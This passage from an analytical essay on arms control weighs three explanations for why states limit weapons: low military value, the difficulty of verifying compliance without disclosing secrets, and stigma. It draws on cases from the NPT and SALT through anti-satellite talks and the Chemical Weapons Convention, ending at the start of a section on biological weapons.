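The superpowers cooperated most closely on stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. After China tested a bomb in October 1964, officials in Washington worried that many other countries would follow. Robert McNamara, Johnson's defence secretary, estimated that as many as eight could soon acquire nuclear weapons, including West Germany, India, Japan and Sweden. A small country with a bomb could resist pressure from either superpower, or start a regional nuclear war that drew both of them in. Cameron finds that Moscow had much the same fears.

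The United States and the Soviet Union settled their main dispute over the NPT in the second half of 1966. The United States quietly dropped a plan for a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries. The Soviet Union stopped seeking wording that would have banned NATO's existing arrangements, under which allied forces trained to deliver American nuclear weapons in wartime. Both then promised in the treaty not to hand nuclear weapons to other states, which neither much wanted to do anyway. They promised only to pursue negotiations on their own arsenals, with no duty to reach an agreement.

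The NPT required far more of countries without the bomb, and their choices fit the low-value thesis fairly well. West Germany and Japan lived under American protection, which gave them at least part of the security a bomb would have. India, Pakistan and Israel had hostile neighbours and no comparable guarantee, and they refused to sign. So the treaty shows that rivals can work together on even the most valuable weapon when the danger comes from third parties, but it is much weaker evidence that they will restrain themselves.

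### Limiting a weapon and giving it up

A state that can already destroy its rival gains little from another warhead, even though its security may depend on the first few hundred. It loses little under a ceiling set well above that number, so both the low-value thesis and the shared-danger view can explain why the superpowers accepted ceilings.

The two explanations predict that states will give up different weapons. If shared danger drives agreement, states should first give up the weapons that most reward a first strike, even if those are militarily useful. If low military value drives it, they should give up the weapons they value least. SALT I supports the low-value thesis because it did not limit MIRVs, while START I supports the shared-danger view because the heavy missiles it halved were both useful and dangerous.

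Cheating also matters less under a ceiling than under a ban. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rival secretly keeps 50 extra missiles. If each side is allowed 1,000, the rival has 1,050 and gains almost nothing, but if each side is allowed none, it has the only 50 missiles in the world. A high ceiling therefore keeps V and H small in the inequality R > V + qH, even for a weapon whose V and H would be enormous under a ban. The difference between limiting such a weapon and giving it up is one of degree while the numbers are high. It becomes one of kind once they fall close to what a state needs to retaliate, because a little cheating could then end mutual vulnerability. No Cold War treaty brought either superpower near that point.

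Gray disagreed that the surplus was worthless. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe, if necessary by using nuclear weapons first, and he argued that it could not accept a stability that ruled out first use. Jervis replied that any war between the superpowers might escalate out of control, and that this risk would deter Moscow even if an American first strike could not succeed. He conceded, though, that arms control is pointless or even dangerous if leaders believe that only superior forces for destroying enemy weapons can deter. Successive American presidents seem to have accepted parts of both arguments. They signed limits on numbers but kept improving their missiles, partly because, as Cameron explains, they thought a technical lead reassured their allies.

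The lead never let either side escape retaliation. Green acknowledges, in a passage quoted in the Arms Control Association's review of *The Revolution That Failed*, that nuclear stalemate lasted throughout the Cold War despite the superpowers' attempts to undermine it. He thinks the competition still brought political benefits, such as forcing a rival to spend money. If he is right, the weapons that the treaties did not limit had bargaining value apart from their use in a nuclear war.

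### How the limits ended

The ABM Treaty let either party withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. Officials at the Pentagon and on Nixon's National Security Council staff had insisted on this clause, although the Soviet delegates thought it unnecessary. President George W. Bush used it to withdraw in 2002, saying that the United States needed defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states. The low-value thesis would predict this outcome, because missile defence technology had improved and the United States was giving up more by staying in the treaty.

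The aftermath was less dramatic than the theory of mutual vulnerability might suggest. Russia abandoned START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. But the two countries kept cutting their forces, and in 2010 they signed New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Overall, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences report *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War*, the arsenals fell from about 31,000 American and 40,000 Soviet warheads to roughly 4,000 strategic warheads each, though the two governments made many of these cuts without a treaty. Russia's response may have been muted partly because the United States built only a few dozen long-range interceptors, far too few to stop a Russian attack. Russia was still uneasy, and President Vladimir Putin repeatedly made legal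 limits on missile defence a condition for talks on further nuclear cuts (Péczeli, 2024, *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*).

New START lasted until February 2026, though Russia suspended its part in the treaty's inspections and data exchanges in 2023. According to Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, the two main obstacles to extending the limits were Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries that the US arsenal was too small now that China was expanding its own. Gray would have expected the first, and the second is what the low-value thesis predicts when extra warheads start to look useful again.

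China also makes parity much harder to define. Two rivals can agree on equal numbers, but three cannot each have as many weapons as the other two combined. This should not matter under mutual vulnerability, since a state needs only enough surviving weapons to retaliate, however many its rivals have, but American officials have not been willing to rely on that.

According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's central limits while the two sides negotiated a new agreement. His administration wanted a deal that included China, but by December 2026 it had not begun negotiations with Russia or China. It was also planning a much larger missile defence, the "Golden Dome", which Trump had announced in January 2025.

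On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen for 80 minutes. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but did not agree to limit the weapons themselves. Recognising a shared danger, even in a joint declaration, is therefore not enough to produce limits.

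## The case that agreement depends on checking compliance safely

Two governments can both want a limit on a weapon and still fail to agree on one, because each needs to know whether the other is complying. They could let inspectors in, but inspectors who can see enough to rule out cheating may also see where a country is weak. This is the disclosure problem, the risk that inspections reveal military or commercial secrets beyond what the agreement covers. Coe and Vaynman think it is the main reason arms control is so rare.

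Coe and Vaynman start with the money that arms races waste. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. If two rivals could foresee where an arms race would leave them, they could agree on that outcome in advance and save the money. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain why they don't, since a state can prove that it isn't arming by opening its bases and factories. Coe and Vaynman ask why states so seldom do that.

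### A model of cheating and inspection

Their model has two states, which we can call the builder and the watcher. The builder can try to develop a new weapon in secret. The watcher can respond by arming, imposing sanctions or attacking, all of which are costly. In a deal, the builder promises not to arm, and in return the watcher gives it more of whatever they are quarrelling over. If the watcher catches the builder cheating, it withdraws this reward.

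Leaving out the discount that Coe and Vaynman apply to future payoffs, a deal without inspections can work if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon in any one period, G is what the builder gains if it does, and k is the cost of trying. The left-hand side is what the builder expects to lose by cheating. S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, so it is the most the watcher can offer as a reward. The builder forfeits S if the weapon works, because the weapon then becomes public. If the effort has not yet worked, the builder forfeits S only if the watcher detects the effort, which happens with probability τ.

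Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ = 0.1, k = 1, S = 10 and G = 40. The temptation is 0.1 × 40 − 1 = 3, and the left-hand side is 1 + 9τ, so the watcher needs at least a 22% chance of detecting a secret effort in each period. If G doubles to 80, the minimum rises to 67%. If G falls to 20, the deal holds even if the watcher has no chance of detecting a secret effort. In this model, military value therefore matters because it determines how closely the rivals have to watch each other.

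When spies and satellites can't detect enough cheating, the builder has to allow inspections, which creates the disclosure problem. Suppose the watcher still needs to catch 67% of secret efforts, but any inspections that catch more than half would also reveal so much about the builder's defences that the watcher would rather attack than keep the deal. The builder will refuse such inspections, so no level of openness suits both sides.

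Coe and Vaynman also argue that if inspections reveal only whether the builder is cheating, a deal is always possible, however valuable the weapon. With good enough monitoring, the watcher would learn of any cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal, so it risks nothing by making one. If they are right, rivals could give up even a central weapon, and low military value is not, in principle, necessary for agreement.

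The disclosure problem adds one term to the earlier inequality for when a state accepts an agreement:

R > V + qH + D

D is the harm done by the secrets that inspections give away. For the central weapon in the earlier illustration (R = 30, V = 20, H = 40), cutting the chance of unseen cheating, q, to 0.1 brought the right-hand side down to 24 and made agreement possible. If those inspections also expose secrets worth 8, the right-hand side rises to 32 and the state refuses again. Lighter inspections might make agreement possible again. With q at 0.2 and D at 1, the right-hand side is 20 + 8 + 1 = 29, just under the 30 that the state gains. Negotiators therefore have good reason to argue at length over which buildings inspectors may enter. The marginal weapon needed no inspections, so the state never has to risk its secrets to give it up.

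When V is larger than R, the state always refuses under the simpler inequality, but in Coe and Vaynman's model it can still accept, because its rival can make up the difference with concessions elsewhere. This is a strong assumption, since rivals may have nothing suitable to trade, and a concession can be hard to take back if the deal collapses.

The model also assumes that the watcher acts on what it finds. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington usually doesn't, because it wants to protect the arms control process and is "loath to call out" an opponent's violations. If so, better detection deters less cheating than the model implies.

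### Iraq, battleships and bombers

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers during the Cold War. They chose these arms races for variety rather than at random, but together they account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Most of the obstruction happened at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him at the time, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would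 endanger the regime. American officials, largely unaware of this concern, took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide. The case shows that a state can refuse inspections for reasons unrelated to its weapons, although Iraq did plan to restart its programmes once sanctions ended.

The period between the wars is a more useful comparison for the low-value thesis. The 1922 naval treaty capped battleships even though they were militarily central, while efforts to limit aircraft and armies failed. If low military value made agreement possible, battleships should have been harder to limit than aircraft, whose importance was still uncertain. The ease of checking compliance explains the difference better. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear about any new one. But aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian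 to military work, and American officials ruled out limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify where civilian industry ended and military production began.

Inspections might have solved this, and France insisted on them for any deal on air or land forces. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would discover how few supplies it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried that revealing the "bareness of the cupboard" might lead France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it. The United States feared that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines. France, Britain and the United States had all seen that thorough inspection was possible, because Allied inspectors had spent years in German factories and barracks after the First World War, but Germany couldn't keep them out because it had lost the war.

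American officials had recognised the same problem by 1951, when a CIA report on disarmament concluded that more thorough inspection would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would force the United States to disclose more of its secrets. The CIA also tried to work out which side would gain more from what inspectors learned by accident. In Coe and Vaynman's account, most of the superpowers' later agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself, and the INF Treaty became possible only after negotiators found a form of inspection that both sides considered safe.

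### Distinguishability and integration

The disclosure problem is much worse for some weapons than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) attributes this difference to two features of the underlying technology. Nearly all of this technology has civilian as well as military uses.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian one. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by what the technology looks like, how people make it, how they deploy it, and how fast they could convert a civilian version into a weapon. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship carries, but the nerve agent sarin and ethylene glycol, a common industrial chemical, are both clear, odourless liquids. After 1918 the German firm Rheinmetall made artillery under cover of railway work while Allied inspectors were in the country. The harder it is to tell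 the two uses apart, the more access inspectors need.

Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by the range of tasks the technology performs and by how cheap it is to make and adapt, and they rate military and civilian use separately. High integration makes it more dangerous to give inspectors access. An inspector who visits a drone factory to look for armed drones may also learn commercial secrets and the weak points of other military drones. Integration is different from military value. A long-range nuclear missile is among the most valuable weapons, but it does one job and usually sits apart from other forces, so an inspector at a missile silo learns little about tanks or fighter aircraft.

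Vaynman and Volpe looked for every technology that states have used as a weapon, or as a platform for one, since the industrial revolution. They drew on existing lists of military technologies, the texts of all arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010, and histories of failed negotiations, and arrived at 24 technologies. They rated each technology's distinguishability and integration as high or low, and split it into separate periods when its ratings changed, for a total of 29 episodes. For each episode they wrote a case study and examined whether states had tried to agree on limits, what monitoring they chose, and what officials saw as the obstacles.

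| Civilian and military uses | Integration | Main obstacle expected | Episodes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | Neither detection nor disclosure | 2 | Limits on long-range missiles from the 1970s and on weapons in space before 1970 |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | Detecting violations | 6 | Limits on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons; none on early firearms, early long-range rockets or hypersonic vehicles |
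| Easy to tell apart | High | Protecting secrets | 16 | Limits in many cases, including warships, tanks and combat aircraft |
| Hard to tell apart | High | Both detection and disclosure | 5 | No limits on cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles or, after 1970, space technology; the BWC is the exception |

Both the number of agreements and their form fit the theory. Where the technology was easy to recognise but widely used, states either relied on their own intelligence gathering, as they did for warships, or limited inspections, as the CFE Treaty did by restricting when and where inspectors could look for tanks. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination in the last row of the table the "dead zone", and they expect military AI to fall into it.

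### The 1964 missile freeze

In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed that the superpowers freeze their numbers of bombers, missile defences, and medium- and long-range missiles. Space rockets complicated the plan from the start because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space programme as for its missiles, as American intelligence had reported in 1962. A government could therefore stockpile missiles and call them space launchers. The American plan allowed unlimited production of space boosters, subject to inspection. Each side would declare its factories, announce its launches, and let the other examine each rocket before launch.

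Moscow rejected the inspections, and Washington may not have wanted them either. The US arms control agency warned that checking warheads "might disclose sensitive US information", and officials privately decided that opening such factories to inspectors was not in the American interest.

By the early 1970s, space launchers and long-range missiles had become easy to tell apart. The launchers had grown larger and still took off from well-known pads after days of preparation, while the missiles had moved into hardened silos, often in remote places. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence analysts could easily distinguish Soviet missiles from space launchers, and the United States stopped asking for inspections in the SALT talks.

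Coe and Vaynman attribute the same change to better satellites, which could count silos from above. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the rockets themselves had diverged, which removed the dual-use problem regardless of any improvement in satellites. The two explanations are hard to separate because a silo only helps an outsider who can see it.

The missile balance, rather than verification, could also explain why the two countries agreed to limits in 1972 but not in 1964. In 1964 the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States and expected to catch up. A freeze would have locked in its inferiority, so by the low-value thesis Moscow should have refused one regardless of the inspection terms. By 1972 it had caught up, and SALT I let both sides keep the launchers they had. The internal American documents show that verification mattered to Washington, but they don't show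 that the Soviet leadership would have accepted a freeze that satisfied the inspectors.

### Three failures to limit anti-satellite weapons

For anti-satellite weapons, the technology changed in the opposite direction. Satellites of the 1960s did one or two jobs each, and American intelligence could generally tell a scientific satellite from a military one. A 1966 report concluded that it would be "extremely difficult to conceal" a programme for putting bombs in orbit. The United States therefore accepted the Outer Space Treaty's ban on orbiting nuclear weapons without asking for inspections.

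During the 1970s, spacecraft became able to manoeuvre, meet and dock. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. Satellites also became useful for far more than watching missile silos. Armies began to use them for navigation and targeting, and companies began to use them for shipping and communications.

The superpowers tried to limit anti-satellite weapons three times. President Jimmy Carter wanted a verifiable ban, and he issued a directive, *Arms Control for Anti-satellite Systems* (1978), three months before the first talks opened. His officials knew that checking a ban would be very hard. The Soviet delegates kept asking to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. The Americans refused but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless, and they suspected that the Soviet Union could hide weapons on its own satellites. The talks ended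 in 1979 without an agreement.

In 1981–82 Moscow made new proposals, which George Shultz, President Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, rejected, saying that compliance could not be verified. In a 1984 report to Congress, Reagan's administration argued that many spacecraft had some ability to attack satellites, so nobody could verify a complete ban from the ground, and that giving Soviet inspectors access to American space systems could "create an unacceptable risk". The last attempt, in 1987–89, failed because American officials insisted that a ban would need on-site inspection but would not accept the exposure that came with it.

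Poor relations can't fully explain the failures. The first talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and the same governments signed SALT II that June. During the last round, they were also agreeing to detailed missile inspections.

Reagan's report is weak evidence for the verification argument. His administration was developing an anti-satellite weapon, which it tested successfully in 1985, and a government that wants to keep a weapon can always say that a ban would be impossible to check. The Carter record is better evidence, because Carter wanted the ban and his officials still couldn't see how to verify it.

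But the military value of anti-satellite weapons was rising along with integration, because the more an army relies on satellites, the more its enemy gains from destroying them. By 1982 the CIA expected Soviet forces to depend increasingly on satellites for navigation and targeting, and Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that this growing use made both superpowers more eager to threaten each other's satellites. The low-value thesis would therefore also predict the same three failures.

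Even without a treaty, both superpowers stopped testing anti-satellite weapons during the 1980s, although the Soviet Union kept its existing system. This restraint fits the information view fairly well, because a test against a real satellite is much easier to detect than a weapon hidden aboard a spacecraft. For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states visibly do rather than what they possess.

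### When value and verification predict the same thing

Vaynman and Volpe criticise the idea that states refuse limits because a technology promises them a military advantage. They argue that this idea ignores the civilian economy and can't easily explain why states fail to limit expensive or destabilising weapons when restraint would leave both sides safer. The point about the civilian economy is fair. The other is a weaker objection to the low-value thesis than it seems, because a weapon can be expensive and dangerous to everyone and still be central to a state's defence. A much better counterexample would be a weapon that both sides thought marginal and failed to restrain only because they couldn't check on each other.

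Vaynman and Volpe don't rate military value, so their data can't be used to identify such a weapon. They assume that other things are equal and look for the separate effect of technology. That is reasonable for developing a theory, but in practice other things were not equal. Only two episodes fall in the most favourable category. One is early space technology, where they note that neither superpower had much incentive to cheat on the Outer Space Treaty, since missiles delivered nuclear warheads better and more cheaply. The other is long-range missiles, where the first limits required little sacrifice.

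Vaynman and Volpe's choice of cases also removes some evidence about value. They leave out bayonets and other edged weapons because these had so little effect on modern military power that states had no reason to control them. The sufficiency version of the low-value thesis needs to explain such cases. Vaynman and Volpe also leave out technologies that help weapons work without being weapons, such as electricity, semiconductors and powerful computers. Most of these would have fallen into the dead zone, and states have never agreed to limit them, so including them would have made the theory look stronger. But they think that would have been misleading, because states gain little from mutual restraint on such technologies and may both benefit from competing. Disclosure may therefore not be what prevents those agreements.

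The information view also explains little about negotiations that never begin. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, accepts that verification is a technical challenge but argues that other questions come before the question of how to make an agreement enforceable.

The ratings involve a good deal of judgement, as the BWC shows. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical and biological technology the same scores for the years when states negotiated the two conventions. In both, outsiders struggle to tell military from civilian work, armed forces use the weapons narrowly, and the civilian industry is widespread. Yet they place chemicals among the narrow technologies and biotechnology in the dead zone, arguing that chemical companies in the 1990s were used to regulation and had few secrets left, whereas biotechnology companies had many. But they date the great expansion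 of biotechnology to 1973, when scientists learned to modify organisms genetically, a year after governments signed the BWC.

Vaynman and Volpe's theory cannot explain the BWC by itself, even if the treaty is moved to the other category. They expect agreements in that category either to have intrusive inspections or to cover only what is easy to observe, like the 1925 ban on using germ weapons in war. The BWC has no inspections, and it bans development and production, which are very hard to observe.

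Vaynman and Volpe argue that the low military value of biological weapons helped the United States accept a weakly monitored treaty banning them. The United States saw little use for the weapons, had already decided to give up its own, and assumed that the Soviet Union would have little reason to cheat. A government that believes this doesn't need inspectors, so it never has to decide how much to let them see. Vaynman and Volpe add that the United States might never have accepted the treaty if it had known that the Soviet Union valued the weapons enough to invest heavily in them.

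## The case that stigma can restrain useful weapons

American officials valued chemical weapons much more than biological ones, and the Soviet Union built the world's largest chemical arsenal. If states give up only weapons they can do without, chemical weapons should have been much harder to ban. Banning them did take about two decades longer, but in 1993 Washington and Moscow both signed a treaty to destroy all their chemical weapons. One explanation is stigma. When people come to see a weapon as unacceptable, governments stop using it and may eventually give it up, even if it would help them win.

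### How gas became unacceptable

In *Norms and Deterrence* (1996), the political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald reject the idea that "only useless weapons are banned", which is roughly the low-value thesis. Soldiers have never agreed on how useful gas is. It depends on the wind and is awkward to transport, but armed forces have often rated it well. In the Pacific during the Second World War, American troops didn't use gas against Japanese soldiers dug into caves and tunnels, although Price and Tannenwald argue that it would have been enormously effective there and that Japan posed no threat of retaliating in kind.

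They also warn against inferring that gas had little value from the fact that nobody used it. A taboo can make a weapon less useful, because an army that doesn't expect to use gas buys little of it and hardly trains with it. The low military value would then be real, but the stigma would have caused it.

In 1899 governments at The Hague promised not to fire shells filled with poison gas. Nobody had such shells yet, and delegates agreed largely because they thought the promise unimportant. It did not prevent gas warfare in the First World War. Afterwards, American and British chemical companies that wanted tariffs, and army gas departments that wanted to avoid being closed, spread terrifying stories about future gas attacks. The stories instead strengthened the campaign for a ban. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through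 a ban on any first use of gas, although a subcommittee of experts had unanimously advised treating it like other weapons. The Washington ban never took effect, but it became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

Delegates kept agreeing partly because they thought they were repeating an old promise and giving up very little. The low-value thesis explains this well, but it explains less well why the promise gained force after armies had learned what gas could do.

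The Protocol itself was weak. It covered only use, and *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025) notes that it had no provisions on production, transfers or verification. Many governments also reserved the right to use gas if an enemy used it first. The US Senate did not approve the Protocol until 1974. In the Senate in the 1920s, David Reed argued that gas was kinder than bayonets or shrapnel because it might only blind men for an hour. When Iraq finally admitted in 1988 that it had used gas against Iran, its leaders said that they supported the general ban and were defending their country. They did not argue that gas was kinder than other weapons. Price and Tannenwald see the disappearance of arguments like Reed's as a sign that the taboo had grown stronger.

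### The nuclear taboo

Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, makes a similar argument about nuclear weapons by examining four wars in which the United States could have used them without fear of nuclear retaliation. If only material consequences mattered, the records should show officials discussing targets, stockpiles and the risk of a wider war. If a taboo also mattered, the records should include some officials saying that using the bomb is simply wrong, or complaining that others think so.

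Records from the Korean War show American officials considering both the atomic bomb's military value and its stigma. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, worried that they had too few bombs to spare and that Korea offered few useful targets. They also feared that an atomic attack might fail to decide the war, which would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. But in November 1950 a State Department official wrote that the bomb had the status of "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning" and warned that world opinion would react far worse to atomic bombs than to ordinary ones, even if the military results were identical.

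The taboo during the Korean War was weak at most. Much of the worry about using atomic weapons was about losing allies, which is itself a practical disadvantage. In April 1951 the American commander in Korea received authority for an atomic strike if China launched a major air attack from outside the peninsula. Tannenwald treats Korea as an early stage in the taboo's development, and finds that American leaders gave little serious thought to nuclear use in Vietnam or in the 1991 Gulf War.

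The nuclear taboo is weak evidence about arms control because it covers only the use of nuclear weapons. A state can observe it while keeping thousands of warheads to deter its enemies. Chemical weapons are a better test because the superpowers eventually gave up the weapons themselves.

### Armies that did not want gas

Between the world wars, governments condemned poison gas, submarine attacks on merchant ships, and the bombing of non-military targets. Countries entered the Second World War hoping to avoid all three, but only the restraint on gas lasted. Stigma can't easily explain the difference. In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, the political scientist Jeffrey Legro (1994) attributes it to military culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about the best way to fight.

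Legro's best evidence is how governments reacted to accidents. In August 1940 German aircraft bombed London by mistake, and Britain responded by bombing Berlin. The Royal Air Force had long believed that heavy bombing could win wars, and its leaders had been pressing for more of it. In December 1943 German bombs hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard-gas bombs at Bari, in Italy. About 1,000 civilians died, as well as soldiers, many from the gas. The Allies could have used this as an excuse to start gas warfare, but they censored the news instead. Germany had been just as restrained in 1939, when Polish troops defending a bridge used mustard gas and killed several Germans. The German commanders assumed, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered it.

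Neither side's armed forces liked gas. British army officers resented the civilian chemists who came with it, and air force commanders didn't want it to displace explosives in their bombers. The German army planned fast armoured attacks, which gas would have slowed by clogging supply lines and producing casualties who needed intensive care.

The explanation from military culture is closer to the low-value thesis than to stigma, because an army with no place for gas in its plans doesn't expect to lose much by going without it. But that belief can be mistaken. British tests in December 1939 found that gas was potentially of great value, yet in 1944 the military chiefs still preferred ordinary bombs, although the bombing campaign was not working as intended.

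Price and Tannenwald say that the armies' lack of interest needs explaining too, and that legal and moral opposition had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. This may be partly true, but the complaints Legro reports are mostly about chemists, supply lines and bomb loads rather than cruelty. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, also mentions practical reasons for Germany's restraint, including a shortage of raw materials, new agents that were not ready to deliver, and fear of Allied retaliation. With so many reasons to avoid gas, it is hard to tell whether stigma was necessary for restraint.

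### From deterrent to destruction

Cold War records show more clearly how useful governments thought gas was. In 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, insisted on treating chemical and biological weapons as separate programmes, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. President Nixon kept the chemical arsenal as a deterrent while renouncing biological weapons. Some outside experts also distinguished between the two at a meeting in Massachusetts, according to a record in the Meselson Archive. They thought that a limited chemical deterrent in Europe might be reasonable, given the Soviet stockpile, but that biological weapons added nothing to the nuclear deterrent. In the early 1970s, State Department summaries show, Nixon's science adviser opposed even a ban on producing chemical weapons.

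The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the United States had an estimated 25,000 to 30,000 tons of chemical weapons by 1990. Soviet officials had reportedly put their own total at about 40,000 tons, while the Pentagon estimated it at 75,000. In June 1990, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop production once it took effect and to cut each side's declared stocks to 5,000 tons by 2002. Inspectors would watch the destruction, but they could not rule out that a country had kept undeclared weapons.

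The 5,000 tons were probably meant as a deterrent for as long as other countries might have gas. The White House (1990) said that the two countries would cut their stocks to 500 tons in the first eight years of a global ban, and that a conference would then decide whether enough countries had joined to justify destroying the rest. Governments that wanted to get rid of gas mainly because they found it abhorrent would not have needed that condition.

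The 1990 accord never took effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, went further by banning all chemical weapons, including stocks kept for retaliation. Inspectors monitor the destruction of declared weapons and make routine visits to chemical plants. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site it suspects, but the inspected country may cover equipment, remove papers and negotiate which rooms the inspectors see.

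Chemical companies helped make these inspections acceptable. In September 1989 their representatives met officials from more than 60 countries in Canberra and backed a ban. Companies also advised negotiators and took part in trial inspections at their plants. They wanted to protect their formulas but also to separate their industry from poison gas. The rules let inspectors check whether a plant was making banned chemicals but kept them from taking away its commercial secrets. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, the negotiators had reduced the disclosure problem even though chemicals for civilian and military use remained hard to tell apart.

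Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, close to the Soviet figure from 1990, and finished destroying them in 2017. The United States destroyed the last of its nearly 28,000 tonnes in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline. After that, no member had a declared stockpile, though declarations don't cover everything. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet scientists had developed in secret. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it.

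### What changed first

If falling military value led to the ban, governments should have lost interest in gas before they agreed to give it up. Protective suits don't explain the timing, because both blocs had equipped their troops with masks and suits long before the 1990 accord. Precision weapons are a better explanation, since by the 1980s they could do some of the jobs planners had assigned to gas, such as disrupting airfields. But in December 1987 the United States resumed production of nerve-gas shells after an 18-year pause, so Washington still thought gas was worth paying for. Reagan's officials saw the shells partly as a way to get Moscow to negotiate, which would give the weapons bargaining value even if no one fired them.

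American policy changed much more as the confrontation in Europe ended. When Bush signed the accord with Gorbachev in 1990, the Warsaw Pact was already falling apart. In May 1991, three months after American forces defeated a chemically armed Iraq without using gas, he promised to give up the whole stockpile and the right to retaliate with it once a global ban took effect. The low-value thesis fits these decisions well, because the United States could punish a gas attack with nuclear weapons or with much better conventional ones.

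Soviet policy changed earlier, more than two years before the Berlin Wall fell. Gorbachev announced in April 1987 that the Soviet Union had stopped making chemical weapons, and in August his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted challenge inspections that the inspected state could not refuse. Moscow may already have valued chemical weapons less, but the secret work on Novichok suggests that at least some Soviet officials still valued them. Gorbachev's wider change of policy is a more likely explanation, as Jervis thought it was for the nuclear treaties.

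If checking compliance was the main obstacle, agreement should have followed once both sides would admit inspectors, and to a large extent it did. In 1984 the United States proposed letting inspectors go almost anywhere at short notice. This was easy to propose because Moscow had resisted intrusive inspection for decades and seemed sure to refuse. After Moscow accepted, American officials worried about what inspectors might see at secret American sites, and in 1991 Washington asked for the weaker rules that ended up in the treaty.

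If stigma drives restraint, agreement should follow public revulsion. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing thousands of civilians. The following January, 149 countries met in Paris and reaffirmed the Geneva Protocol, and talks on a global ban sped up. But the Soviet Union had accepted inspectors seven months before Halabja, and the UN Security Council never imposed sanctions on Iraq for its gas attacks. States had also kept large chemical arsenals for more than sixty years despite the stigma.

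The record therefore fits a change in Soviet politics followed by a fall in the military value of gas better than it fits sudden revulsion. Stigma is more useful for explaining why governments chose to abolish gas when they only capped long-range missiles in the same years. But low value could also explain this choice, because nuclear weapons could deter a gas attack, while gas could not replace nuclear weapons.

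### Syria and the fear of reprisal

Since the First World War, states have mostly used gas against enemies who could not retaliate with gas. Italy used it in Ethiopia in 1935–36, and Iraq used it against Iran and its own Kurds. Scharre and Lamberth count a weapon's horribleness among the reasons states want arms control, but they think fear of enemy reprisal, rather than the world's disapproval, restrains armies during war.

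Price and Tannenwald answer by citing wars in which one side had gas, faced no chemical retaliation, and still did not use it. Their examples include the French in Algeria, the Americans in Korea and Vietnam, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Vietnam is an awkward example because American forces used tear gas and herbicides there on a huge scale, although Washington held that the Geneva Protocol did not cover either. Price and Tannenwald also explain the pattern of gas attacks differently, arguing that governments linked the ban to "civilised" warfare and felt less bound by it elsewhere. Italian officials defended gassing Ethiopians by arguing that Ethiopia did not deserve to rank as a civilised nation.

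Syria is the hardest recent case for the stigma argument. In August 2013, a sarin attack on rebel-held suburbs of Damascus killed hundreds of people. Price (2013) argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo* that the attack was strengthening the taboo, since both sides denied using gas and governments widely condemned the attack. Denials are easy to make, however. They show that a government expects some consequences if others blame it for a gas attack, but those consequences may be too mild to prevent one.

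The international response is better evidence for Price's view. Price points out in *The World's Red Line* (2013) that this attack moved the United States and others to act when more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not. President Obama threatened air strikes, and within weeks Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and agreed to hand over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The rebels could not have forced this by threatening to use gas themselves. The stigma made an outside power willing to threaten Syria, so disapproval and fear of reprisal worked together. But the threat did not last. Syrian forces were dropping chlorine on rebel areas by 2014 and used sarin again in 2017.

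## Whether Washington gave up biological weapons because they were marginal

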